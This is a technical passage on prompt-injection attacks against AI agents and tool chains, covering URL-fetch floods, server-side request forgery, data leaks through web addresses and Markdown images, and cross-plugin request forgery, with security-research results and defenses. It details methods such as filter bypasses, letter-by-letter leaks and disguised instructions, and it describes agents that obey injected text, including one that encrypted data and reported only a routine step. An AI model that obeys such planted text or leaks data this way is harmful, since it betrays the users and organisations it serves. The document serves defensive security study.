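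Agents give attackers more ways to reach a tool that fetches URLs. Flesch's attack required a direct request to OpenAI's service. With indirect prompt injection, text on a popular page could send the agents of many unrelated users to the same victim's website, and an attacker who has hijacked agents could use them as a botnet.

Agents can also make requests that need more processing than a request for an image. They use search boxes, fill in forms and start purchases, and the server usually has to process each of these afresh. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports figures from DataDome, which sells bot protection. In a sample of traffic from Meta's personal agent, Muse, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. This shows that agents regularly reach the parts of a site that a cache can't protect, though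 it isn't evidence of attacks, because the daily pattern looked like ordinary use.

DataDome's *Double Agents* (2026) also describes AI fetchers carrying hostile requests. A Perplexity fetcher requested a shop's product page with a script hidden in the address, and a Meta crawler made a similar request to a tourism site. A request from OpenAI's GPTBot contained a command to make a financial news site's database pause for 15 seconds, a common test for a security flaw. Someone also used the AI browser Comet to attempt sign-ups every six to eight seconds.

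The four cases are leads for further investigation, and none was a reflected flood. DataDome sells a defense against the problem, does not report that any of the probes succeeded, and infers how the attackers got the fetchers to act. The GPTBot case is especially unclear, because that crawler collects training data and does not open links for users. It may have found the hostile address on a web page, where an attacker or an old security scan had left it. The person behind such a probe also would not normally see how long the database paused, which is what the test measures.

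### The site owner's choices

A site owner is unlikely to stop such a flood with a robots.txt file. The requests in Flesch's log carried the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses for visits that users initiate, and OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to them. An earlier version of the documentation had indicated that ChatGPT-User would follow those rules, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

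The owner can instead configure the server to refuse every request with that name. If a refusal takes 500 bytes, the victim in the example sends 2.5 megabytes instead of 500 megabytes, and the amplification falls from 2,000 to 10. The server still has to accept and answer 5,000 connections, unless a firewall or a delivery network stops them first.

Refusing requests also removes the site from some AI answers, and how many depends on which fetcher the owner blocks. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT indexing tool*, a checklist for site owners, blocking ChatGPT-User stops ChatGPT from opening the site's pages during a conversation. Blocking OAI-SearchBot, which builds the search index, makes the pages much less likely to appear in ChatGPT's search answers. Blocking GPTBot affects only future training. An owner who blocks all of OpenAI's addresses shuts out all three fetchers, although blocking ChatGPT-User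 alone would have stopped a flood like the one in Flesch's log.

A rate limit keeps the site available to AI users in normal times, but the usual practice of limiting each address separately works badly here. Flesch saw requests from about 20 addresses at once. If the site allows each address 60 requests a minute, 1,200 still get through in the first minute, and the victim sends 120 megabytes. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) argues that rate limiting can no longer contain modern crawlers, and instead groups related addresses from the same data center. A shared limit for all requests labeled ChatGPT-User would work similarly, but during a flood, real users' requests would compete with the attacker's for the few the limit allows.

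The owner can also test visitors. Radware found that it could block the Facebook flood by redirecting each request and checking whether the visitor returned a cookie, a small identifying file. Ordinary browsers return cookies automatically, but simple fetchers don't. The test also blocks harmless fetches, and browser-based agents may pass it. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) reports that many site operators already respond to suspected bots with refusals, puzzles and strict rate limits, which deprives users and sites of useful services.

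Paying a content delivery network to absorb the traffic avoids most of these losses. This works best for pages that are the same for everyone. Unless the owner configures the network to ignore additions to a web address that don't change the page, requests for each variation will reach the original server. The owner may still have to pay for the extra traffic.

Before choosing, the owner should check who is sending the requests. In January 2025, DataDome counted nearly 600,000 requests from bots that pretended to be visitors arriving from ChatGPT, and a bot can copy a crawler's name just as easily. OpenAI publishes the addresses its crawlers use, so the owner can compare them with those in the log. Agents that use an ordinary browser without a bot name are harder to identify, and Pogorelec notes that controls based on bot names do not cover them. DataDome's count of requests from agentic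 browsers rose from 12.5 million in August 2026 to 58.2 million in September.

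## Access to private networks and data leaks through web addresses

A flood requires thousands of requests, but an attacker can also do serious harm with just one. That request may reach a private server that the attacker can't contact directly, or its address may carry a secret to a server that the attacker runs.

### Requests from inside the network

Many organizations run databases, administration pages and other services that outsiders should not be able to reach. A firewall blocks connections to them from the internet but allows connections from the organization's own network. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a machine on that network to send a request to one of these services.

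Suppose a company's website lets visitors import a picture from any web address, and an attacker enters the address of the company's internal staff directory. The web server opens it like any other address. The directory responds because the request comes from inside the network, and the web server passes the response to the attacker. Even if the attacker sees only an error message, its wording or how long it takes to arrive may reveal whether a server exists at that address.

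The attack works because operators often rely on network location instead of a password. Some programs accept connections only through the loopback address, which programs on the same computer use to reach one another. Since no other machine can connect, developers may leave out the login.

Cloud companies also rely on location when they hand out credentials. A program on a rented machine often needs credentials to use the customer's storage or databases. So that developers don't have to store them on the machine, the cloud company runs a metadata service that gives programs temporary credentials, at a fixed address that only the machine can reach. If an attacker gets a fetching tool on the machine to open that address, the credentials may appear in the tool's result, and the attacker can often use them from elsewhere until they expire. Amazon's newer version of the service first requires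 a different kind of request, which a tool that only fetches pages can't send, but customers can still allow the older version.

On an ordinary website, the attacker types the address into a field, but with an agent, the model fills in the address, so the attacker has to influence the model. The tool sends the request from wherever it runs, so the model needs no access to the private network. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own legitimate access on behalf of someone who has none.

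A model can trigger a tool call just by repeating text. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat text formatted as a tool call, and the host ran the repeated text as a real call with the attacker's values. The researchers reproduced this in six agent frameworks and concluded that a tool should never treat its inputs as safe just because a model supplied them.

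### The TicketOracle experiment

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a concert website called TicketOracle to test server-side request forgery (SSRF) through a chat assistant. The assistant has one tool, which opens a web address and returns the text. The tool is meant for the site's own event pages but accepts any address. The same computer runs an administration program on the loopback address, with user records and commands for deleting users and events. The attacker can only chat with the assistant and post reviews, and has to guess the administration addresses from common naming conventions.

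The experiment has five scenarios. In port probing, the attacker asks the assistant to connect to a port, a numbered entry point on the computer, and learns from the reply whether a program is listening there. In the data leak, the assistant opens the page of user records and repeats its contents. In the deletion scenario, it opens an address that removes a user or an event. The blind request also changes data, but the server sends an empty reply, so the researchers checked a log to confirm that the request had worked. In the last scenario, the attacker hides the instruction in a review, and the assistant reads it when an innocent user asks about the concert.

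The researchers tested seven models in April 2026, with ten trials per scenario. The table shows the number of successful attacks. The results for the four direct attacks are from the ordinary version of the site. The results for the planted review are from a version whose system prompt contained a list of permitted addresses and an instruction to refuse all others.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Deletion | Blind request | Planted review, stricter prompt |
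|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model's refusal in one scenario did not reliably predict its behavior in another. GPT-oss never revealed the user records but carried out the deletion every time. Gemini refused the fairly harmless request to probe a port but deleted data in all ten trials.

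The ten trials took place in one conversation, so they were not independent. A model that has complied once has its earlier answer in context and may repeat it. Claude's refusals grew shorter as the request was repeated, until they were nearly single words. A score of 10 or 0 may therefore reflect one early response. The researchers used simple attacks and did not refine them against the models that refused, so the zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude are weak evidence of how those models would respond to a more persistent attacker.

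The stricter prompt stopped all four direct attacks on every model. It failed against the planted review on Llama, because the review included a claim that the operator had added the private address to the permitted list. With the ordinary prompt, the planted review had succeeded in 6 of 10 trials on Llama, 5 of 10 on GPT-oss and none on the others. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on Llama. However, they had also added the claim about the permitted list to the review, which may explain the increase just as well.

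The researchers think the flaw lies in the application, and that the model affects how likely an attack is to succeed. The results support this, since success rates on the same website ranged from zero to 100% depending on the model. TicketOracle has two faults that would be dangerous with any model. Its tool accepts any address, and its administration program deletes data in response to a plain page request without a login. Requiring a login would have stopped every attack except port probing, even with Llama. The researchers recommend the same fix as for OWASP's weather plugin, with the model supplying only the event's name.

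### Flaws in real tools

Similar flaws exist in tools that people use. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined five popular open-source agents with a program that looks for risky paths through an agent's code and tests them in staged conversations. The program confirmed 44 flaws, including CVE-2026-10177, an SSRF flaw in the coding agent Aider.

In the test, a project's introductory file described the address of a cloud metadata service as a source of internal documentation. A later message told Aider to write a function that fetched the documentation, and to open the address to test the connection. Aider asks the user to confirm before it opens an address it finds in a message. If the user agrees, it sends the request without checking whether the address is internal.

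The confirmation didn't prevent the attack because it relied on the user to judge the address with little information. The project's own file describes the address as documentation, and few users would recognize it as the place where a cloud machine gets its credentials. A useful prompt would have to tell users that the address is on a private network, but Aider did not check whether it was.

Aider then wrote the requested function and saved it in the project. This function also opened any address it received, so the user's own software could end up with the same flaw as the agent.

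The test shows that Aider sent requests to the metadata address, but Lv and colleagues do not report that it received any credentials. A laptop normally has no metadata service to reach, though an office network may have other private servers. The staged message also told Aider to open the address. An attacker who controls only the project's files would still need the user or the agent to act on them.

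Ananto and colleagues found a flaw in a tool server that takes screenshots of web pages. Their testing program, ToFu, uses a tool's description to infer which inputs the tool should refuse, then sends it those inputs. The screenshot tool's description refers to a "webpage", but the server checks only whether the input has the form of a web address. When ToFu sent the address of a file on the server's disk, the tool reported success and returned a picture of the file.

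The researchers repeated this by hand and also got pictures of folder listings. They say the tool can also take pictures of services on the loopback address and the private network. Their published images show only local files, but the claim is plausible because the server passes the address straight to its browser. The tool also uses saved login cookies by default, so it may open pages that require the user's account. A filter that searches tool results for passwords would probably miss them in a picture.

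Estimates of how many tool servers have SSRF flaws vary widely. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and flagged 29 of them, or 7%. Ananto and colleagues verified seven SSRF bugs across 273 open-source servers. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, cites an industry analysis that puts the share at up to 30%.

Padilla's figure may be too high. His test flags a server if its reply contains cloud metadata or takes over five seconds longer than the reply to a comparison call. In one confirmed case, the server took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. A delay suggests that the server tried to connect but can have other causes, and Padilla reviewed only the stronger findings by hand. Ananto and colleagues' count is probably too low, because when they switched on every check in ToFu, they found five SSRF cases that the normal settings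 had missed in one WordPress server.

Both studies sent hostile addresses directly to the tools, so they measure flaws in the tools, not how often a model would trigger them. Ananto and colleagues also ran another testing program, VIPER-MCP, which has a model operate the tools. ToFu found an SSRF flaw in a server for the content-management system Directus, but VIPER-MCP's model tried only a harmless public address and did not confirm the flaw.

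Most servers in Padilla's study required no login or only a fixed token, so attackers may not need a model to exploit servers like these. The model matters more when the tool runs on a private machine that the attacker can't contact. Attackers can also target hosts. According to *MCP-38*, a host setting up a login to a tool server may fetch several addresses that the server supplies, and a hostile server can supply internal ones.

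### Secrets inside an address

If the user's data are already in the model's context, an attacker can steal them by getting the model to put them in a web address, without needing to reach a private server.

A web address can contain data as well as a location. When someone uses a search engine, for example, the search words usually become part of the address. If injected text gets a model to add a password to the address of an attacker's website, and a tool opens that address, the attacker can read the password in the website's log. This works even if the page doesn't exist or the reply is empty, because the password is sent in the request.

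A tool that can only read pages, like OpenAI's first browser plugin, can still send data in the web addresses it requests. If permission settings let reading tools run without asking the user, those tools can also send data without the user's approval.

The software developer Simon Willison has followed such leaks for years in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. He argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three, and that the third is generally the easiest to remove.

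### Images that load by themselves

Early attacks used images and did not need a fetching tool. When a model writes an image's address in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, many chat programs request and display the image as soon as the answer appears. In 2023, Rehberger and other researchers demonstrated leaks through such images in ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard. Injected text led the model to add an image whose address contained part of the conversation, and the user didn't have to click anything.

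Companies responded by allowing images only from trusted sites, and some later agents similarly restrict their tools to a list of permitted sites. In the cases Willison describes, researchers repeatedly found a permitted site that could pass data on.

| Product | Permitted destination | How data could reach the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Microsoft Teams | A Teams address forwarded requests to any site |
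| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | An old Salesforce domain | The domain had expired, and the researchers registered it |
| Google Antigravity, 2025 | A public service for logging requests | Anyone could create a log there and read it |
| Superhuman, 2026 | Google Docs | A Google form stored data from the image's address |
| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Anthropic's own interface for developers | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's account |

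The Copilot case, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), began with an email. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, got past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. The email covered many common office topics so that Copilot would retrieve it when an employee asked an ordinary question. Copilot removed images and links to outside sites only if they used the usual Markdown notation, so Aim Labs used a rarer notation and sent the data out through the permitted Teams address. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

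A leak can also happen after the agent has finished. In May 2026, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. An injected instruction could make Cowork send a message containing an external image with data in its address, and opening the message sent that data to the attacker. The data could include ready-made download links for the user's files, so a short image address could give the attacker a whole document.

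Anthropic tried to prevent leaks by blocking Claude's page-fetching tool from opening addresses that Claude had composed itself. The tool could open addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had exploited the permission to follow links. Paul's page contained a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out the name. Each link Claude opened revealed one more letter.

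With 26 links to choose from, each request carries about 4.7 bits of information (log₂ 26). A ten-letter name takes ten requests, and every address comes from the attacker's page. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by preventing the tool from opening links it finds on fetched pages, so Claude can no longer use it to follow ordinary links either.

These cases show that real products, including some built on leading models, have leaked data through web addresses. But they are demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show how often such attacks would work or how often criminals have used them.

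### Leaks that the answer does not show

Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured the attack's success rate in a controlled setup in *Silent Egress* (2026). Egress is network traffic that leaves a system. The researchers built an assistant that automatically previews any link in the user's message, and the preview includes the page's main text and links. The user asks only for a summary, but the page contains an instruction, described as a routine connection check, to send the user's secret key to another address.

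The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers placed the instruction in one of four parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the model send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. A request reached the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88.1% (about 89% in the abstract). No request reached it in 120 runs with harmless pages.

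In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless, so a safety check applied only to the answer would have missed these leaks. This is the study's most useful result because it doesn't depend much on the model. Any assistant that can call a tool before answering can leak data in the call and then write a good summary.

Splitting the secret made the attack harder to detect but less reliable. When the model sent the secret whole, a request reached the attacker in 238 of 240 runs, compared with 185 of 240 when it sent the secret in pieces. The researchers detected sensitive data in the first request in 96.7% of runs when the secret was whole and 26.3% when it was split. A filter that checks each request separately may find only a few meaningless characters.

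A run counts as successful if any request arrives, so the 185 runs may not all have leaked the complete secret. Lan and colleagues define a measure of how often all four pieces arrived but don't report a result for it. The lower success rate is unsurprising for a small model that has to keep track of several steps.

They also compared defenses, with 30 runs each. In these tests, the instruction was in the page's main text and the model sent the secret whole.

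| Defense | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and labels | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
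| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The list of permitted domains was the clearest success. The model tried to send the secret in every run, and the tool refused every time because the attacker's domain was not on the list. Such a list can fail when a permitted site passes data on, as in the product cases above.

The filter results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the filter for suspicious addresses looks for words such as "collect" and "steal", and the test attacker's domain was called evil-collector. A real attacker would choose a less obvious name.

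The other two filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they should not affect how often the model attempts an attack. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how the model would know about it. Something else in the setup may have changed, and the drop in attempts doesn't show that the filters block attacks.

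*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) provides a better test of filters that search for the secret. Its hostile pages told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write the secret backward or in another simple code. Without a filter, 56.7% of these attacks succeeded. A filter that looked for the exact secret lowered the success rate only to 50%. A second filter, which reversed the expected codes before searching, stopped all of those attacks, but it missed every attack that used ROT13 instead, a simple letter-substitution code it had not been built to reverse.

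### Larger models and finished products

Lan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model and deliberately made the attack easy, to establish a baseline. They put the secret directly in the context, passed web text to the model without cleaning it, and used a system prompt that explained little except how to call tools. Such a test can show that a leak through a web address is possible and that the visible answer may give no sign of it. It can't provide a leak rate for current products, partly because a product may keep credentials where the model never sees them.

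Rahman and Kim's results show how much the setup matters. They tested the same small model in an agent instructed to protect the secret. Ten kinds of openly worded attack succeeded in an average of 10% of trials. Disguising the attacker's instruction raised the average to 62.5%. The disguised versions either made the secret a required part of a routine step, such as a signature to verify a summary, or gave the attacker's site a name that resembled a trusted one.

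Lan and colleagues argue that their results may underestimate the risk, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better. The other evidence only partly supports this. GPT-4o resisted all of Rahman and Kim's openly worded attacks, but their disguised attacks succeeded in 40% of trials, and two of them succeeded every time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in TicketOracle, but TicketOracle did not test disguises of this kind on them, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains in newer models.

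Copying a disguise that works is easier than inventing a new one. Rahman and Kim rewrote the signature trick five times, and its success rate ranged from zero to 100% depending on the wording. An attacker who tried three of these versions would have about a 96% chance of finding one that worked. Thirteen completely new disguises failed in all 130 trials. Putting some of the failed ideas into the successful template raised their success rate to 25%.

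GPT-4o seemed to resist prompts that identified the secret as a credential. Calling the secret a credential in the successful template reduced the success rate to zero. Willison describes an attack on the coding agent Cursor that avoided this problem by telling the model to look for a "rotten apple", defined as a long string that began with characters typical of a login token.

The same experiments suggest that instructions to the model are an unreliable safeguard. A policy that told GPT-4o to keep the secret confidential made little difference to the disguised attacks. A longer policy, which listed ways of passing on the secret and forbade sending it "in any form", stopped all 120 attacks. When the researchers kept the list but removed that phrase, 48.8% of attacks succeeded.

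Rahman and Kim also tried their disguised pages on the finished ChatGPT product, using their own account and a made-up secret. None of the 48 valid attempts worked, though with so few trials the true success rate could still be as high as 7.4%. The product adds its own instructions, tools and possibly filters to the model, and the researchers could not tell which of these stopped the attacks. They also counted a leak only if the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply. In Silent Egress, 95% of the leaks left no sign in the reply, so checking only the replies can't establish whether a product leaks secrets through the addresses it opens.

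## How prompt injection and plugin flaws combine

If a model has no tools and no program acts on its answers, a prompt injection can do little more than produce a strange or misleading reply. A flaw in a plugin may also do no harm for years if outsiders can't send the plugin requests. But if an agent reads outsiders' text and can call the plugin, an attacker can use injected instructions to make the agent send a request, which the plugin then carries out with its own permissions.

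PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a lesson for security testers, describes a user who asks an assistant to summarize their latest email. The email contains a request to forward all the user's mail to someone else, and the assistant creates a forwarding rule. The sender, who had no access to the user's mailbox settings, has changed them through the assistant. The rule stays in place after the conversation ends, so later emails leak without further injection.

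### The confused deputy

The assistant in this example is a confused deputy, like a fetching tool that opens a private address for an outsider. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) dates the incident to 1977.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

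Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. It had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have been a good fix, because every new sensitive file would have needed its own check, and some people had good reasons to write in that directory.

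Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

Like the compiler, an agent combines authority from different sources, but it is easier to confuse. The compiler received the file name through a separate input that only the customer filled in, whereas a model's tool call may result from the user's request, a web page or both. Semgrep, a security company, recommends capabilities for agents too. An agent answering one support ticket might then receive access to only that ticket in the database.

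### From a web page to a mailbox

In May 2023, Rehberger, who also tested repeated plugin calls, found that text on a web page could make ChatGPT start a flight search with the Expedia plugin. This made ChatGPT a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* describes a successful repeat of the test with a copy of an ordinary article that had a flight request added at the end. ChatGPT summarized the article correctly, then searched for flights without asking the user.

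An unwanted flight search wastes only a little time and some tokens. For a more serious demonstration, Rehberger chose a plugin from Zapier, a company that connects online services. Users could give the plugin access to their email, files and workplace chat through OAuth, a standard way to let a program act on an account without sharing the password.

*ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's site Embrace The Red, describes an attack that chains two plugins. The user asks ChatGPT to open a page with WebPilot, a browsing plugin, and the page's text brings the attacker's instructions into the context. ChatGPT follows them and calls the Zapier plugin, which uses the user's permissions to fetch their latest email. ChatGPT summarizes the email in 20 words and appends the summary to a web address on the attacker's server. It then calls WebPilot again to open that address, which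 sends the summary to the attacker.

WebPilot opened web pages and Zapier's plugin read the account owner's email, as each was designed to do. Willison (2023) called the attack the first working demonstration he had seen of a prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins.

Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The hostile page normally can't read the reply, so the attacker mainly tries to change something, such as a password or a router setting. In ChatGPT, a plugin's reply entered the same context as the attacker's instructions, and ChatGPT could pass it on. Plugins that only read data were therefore at risk too, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out.

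Zapier soon blocked the attack by requiring confirmation from the logged-in user. A confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because injected text could also have made ChatGPT open the link.

OpenAI then announced that it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Rehberger found that the company did not consistently enforce the rule. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes Chat with Code, an approved plugin that a hostile page could use to make all of a user's private GitHub projects public. OpenAI later removed the plugin. Of the 445 plugins in the store, 51 used OAuth, which gives a rough count of those with rights delegated by the user. Rehberger examined only a few plugins, so it is unclear how many were vulnerable.

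### A support ticket and a read-only database

A newer chain may need only one tool, because a single database tool can have access to everything a company stores. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* (2026), from Trend Micro's AI security arm, TrendAI, describes a test with an agent that answers customer support tickets. The agent reads tickets from a database through an MCP server advertised as read-only. Customers can see the comments on their own tickets. The same database contains login tokens and other secrets that are hidden from customers but readable by the agent.

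The MCP server had an ordinary software flaw. It opened a read-only transaction, a group of database operations that aren't allowed to change anything, and then sent the model's query to the database as plain text. The database accepted several commands in one message, so a query could end the transaction with its first command and change data with later ones.

TrendAI filed a ticket with instructions that looked like an internal procedure. The agent followed them in two tool calls. The first read the secrets, and the second used the flaw to write them into the ticket's comments, where the attacker could read them.

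TrendAI concludes that neither weakness would have been enough without the other. Customers could not send queries to the database themselves, and a truly read-only tool could not have written the comment. However, the agent's job included replying to customers in the comments, and TrendAI does not explain how the agent did this through a read-only connection. If the agent had a separate tool for replies, the injected text could have made it reveal the secrets through that tool, without the flaw in the database tool.

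The database account must also have had permission to write, because the flaw removed only the MCP server's own restriction. A read-only account would have blocked the second call even if the model had obeyed the ticket. An account without access to the secrets would have blocked the first call, and an agent that answers support questions has little need for customers' login tokens.

Datadog Security Labs published the flaw in August 2025, a month after the MCP server was retired, and pointed users to a corrected version. But a ready-made package containing the flaw stayed on Docker Hub, a site for sharing software, until early 2026 and had more than 100,000 downloads. Park treats this as evidence of countless exposed systems in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, but a download count does not show how many people connected the package to an agent that reads strangers' text.

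Park calls injections that turn an agent's approved tools against the people it works for "return-to-tool". He argues that common defenses miss them because the ticket contains no malicious program and the logs show the agent using its own account on tables it is allowed to access. He also says that role-based access control, which assigns permissions by job, covers tables but not individual rows. Companies often set it up this way, though PostgreSQL, the database in this test, can also restrict access to rows.

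TrendAI's other two attacks required no software flaw. In one, a ticket led an agent with ordinary write access to encrypt every customer's email address with a key the attacker had chosen. The agent then set the ticket's priority as usual and reported only that step. In the other, text hidden in a passport image made an agent copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's record, which the company's website then displayed for confirmation. Both attacks worked because the agents had far more access than the person who submitted the ticket or passport.

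### How ChainFuzzer finds and confirms chains

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, searched systematically for chains in 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools. Their testing program first looks through the tools' source code for dangerous operations, such as running a command, querying a database or opening a web address, and keeps only tools whose inputs can affect them. This left 199 tools.

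ChainFuzzer then works backward to find tools that could supply those inputs. It connects two tools if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, or if one saves a file or record that the other later reads. For example, an agent looking for a software fix might search the web, download a result, save it as a file and run it. Each step is reasonable, but together they can run a stranger's code. Many of the possible connections make no sense as real tasks, so a language model discards them. The researchers checked 200 of the remaining 2,388 chains by hand and found 183 (91.5%) entirely correct.

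Next, a language model writes a request meant to make the agent follow the chain, and ChainFuzzer records which tools the agent calls, with what inputs and results. If the agent leaves the chain, perhaps because a file it needs does not exist, the model revises that part of the request. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once it works five times in a row, and it found such requests for 2,213 chains.

In the last phase, ChainFuzzer inserts a harmful test value where untrusted data would enter, either in the user's request or in content that a tool reads. It then checks for evidence at the end of the chain. A web request counts only if it goes to an internal or specially prepared address, and code counts only if it produces a test effect. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer splits, encodes or reformats the value and tries again.

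ChainFuzzer tested 20 agents running on GPT-5.1 and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of them. Wu and colleagues classify 302 of the flaws (82.74%) as needing more than one tool. The search used 120.8 million tokens. At an illustrative $3 per million, that is about a dollar per flaw, so an attacker could easily afford a similar search.

The share of flaws that need several tools may be lower. Every final tool passes its own inputs to a risky operation, so in some chains a direct call to that tool with the same value might have worked. Other chains do need more than one tool. For example, a tool that runs files is harmless until another tool writes something dangerous for it to run. The 365 flaws end at only 199 tools, so some flaws share a final tool, and one repair could fix several of them.

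The evidence is weakest for the largest category, the 121 flaws that involve running commands. ChainFuzzer counted one of these flaws whenever the test value reached the function that runs commands, whether or not it had any effect. Many agents also include such a function on purpose.

Of all the flaws, 225 involved a malicious user and 140 involved content from outside. Users gain nothing new by getting an agent to run a command on their own computer, so the 225 matter mainly for agents that a company hosts for other people. The 140 are closer to Rehberger's chain, but ChainFuzzer still wrote the user's request, which listed the steps in order. An attacker who plants text on a web page can't choose what a stranger asks, though they can test likely requests on their own copy of the agent. ChainFuzzer therefore shows that dangerous paths are common in these agents, but not how often a real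 attack would complete one.

### How repetition changes the odds

An attacker can try a chain many times. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt works 2% of the time, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 100 attempts, the probability is about 87%.

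Real attempts are not independent. The same model often responds to the same text in the same way, so a text that failed once will probably fail again. Suppose an injected text has a 4% chance of working on half of all agents and no chance on the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but 50 attempts on one randomly chosen agent succeed at least once only about 43% of the time. If 2% of agents always followed the injected text and the others never did, the chance of success would stay at 2% however many times the attacker tried. Attempts in one conversation can also influence one another, as in the TicketOracle trials, and an operator may notice the failures and block the sender.

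An attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to succeed. If the attacker finds better wording after ten attempts and doubles the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 4%, the probability of success within 50 attempts rises from 64% to 84%. TrendAI, with ChatGPT's help, needed seven versions of its encryption ticket to get one that worked reliably.

Wu and colleagues compared repetition with variation on 100 flaws that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed. Sending the same test value five times for each flaw worked in 18.2% of trials, while sending five different versions of the value worked in 88.6%. The second figure would be lower for flaws that nobody had yet triggered, but the gap suggests that an attacker gains much more from changing an attack than from repeating it.

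Tests of leading models also show how far the formula's predictions can be from real results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface. The last column gives the formula's prediction based on the success rate of one attempt.

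| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts, but its estimates are much too high for 100 or 200. Attacks probably succeed early against the easiest targets, leaving those that resist most attacks. Repetition still raised the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 more than thirteenfold.

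If 1,000 people's agents read the same planted text and it has a 2% chance of working on each, the attacker can expect an average of 20 victims, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence affects only how far the actual number may be from that average. If most of the agents use the same model, for example, the text may work on a large share of them or on almost none.

### When a combination adds little

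An attack that chains prompt injection with plugin flaws succeeds only if every step does. Its chance of success is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps worked. If the injection succeeds 2% of the time and two later steps each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 1.6% of the time. Adding steps gives the attacker access to more tools but also adds more points where the attack can fail.

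Attack steps often fail even without any defense. In a sample of ChainFuzzer's requests, the original versions spelled out the steps but led the agent through the intended chain in only 27% of runs. Revising them raised this to 95%. In the HalluSquatting trials, several coding assistants downloaded the false project much more often than they carried out the harmful instructions in it.

Combining prompt injection with a plugin flaw also adds little if one of them is enough by itself. Flesch's flood needed no injection, and TrendAI's encryption and passport attacks needed no software flaw. If the plugin has little authority, as with Expedia's flight search, a successful injection may be only a nuisance. The danger increases most when the agent can do something valuable that the attacker can't do directly.

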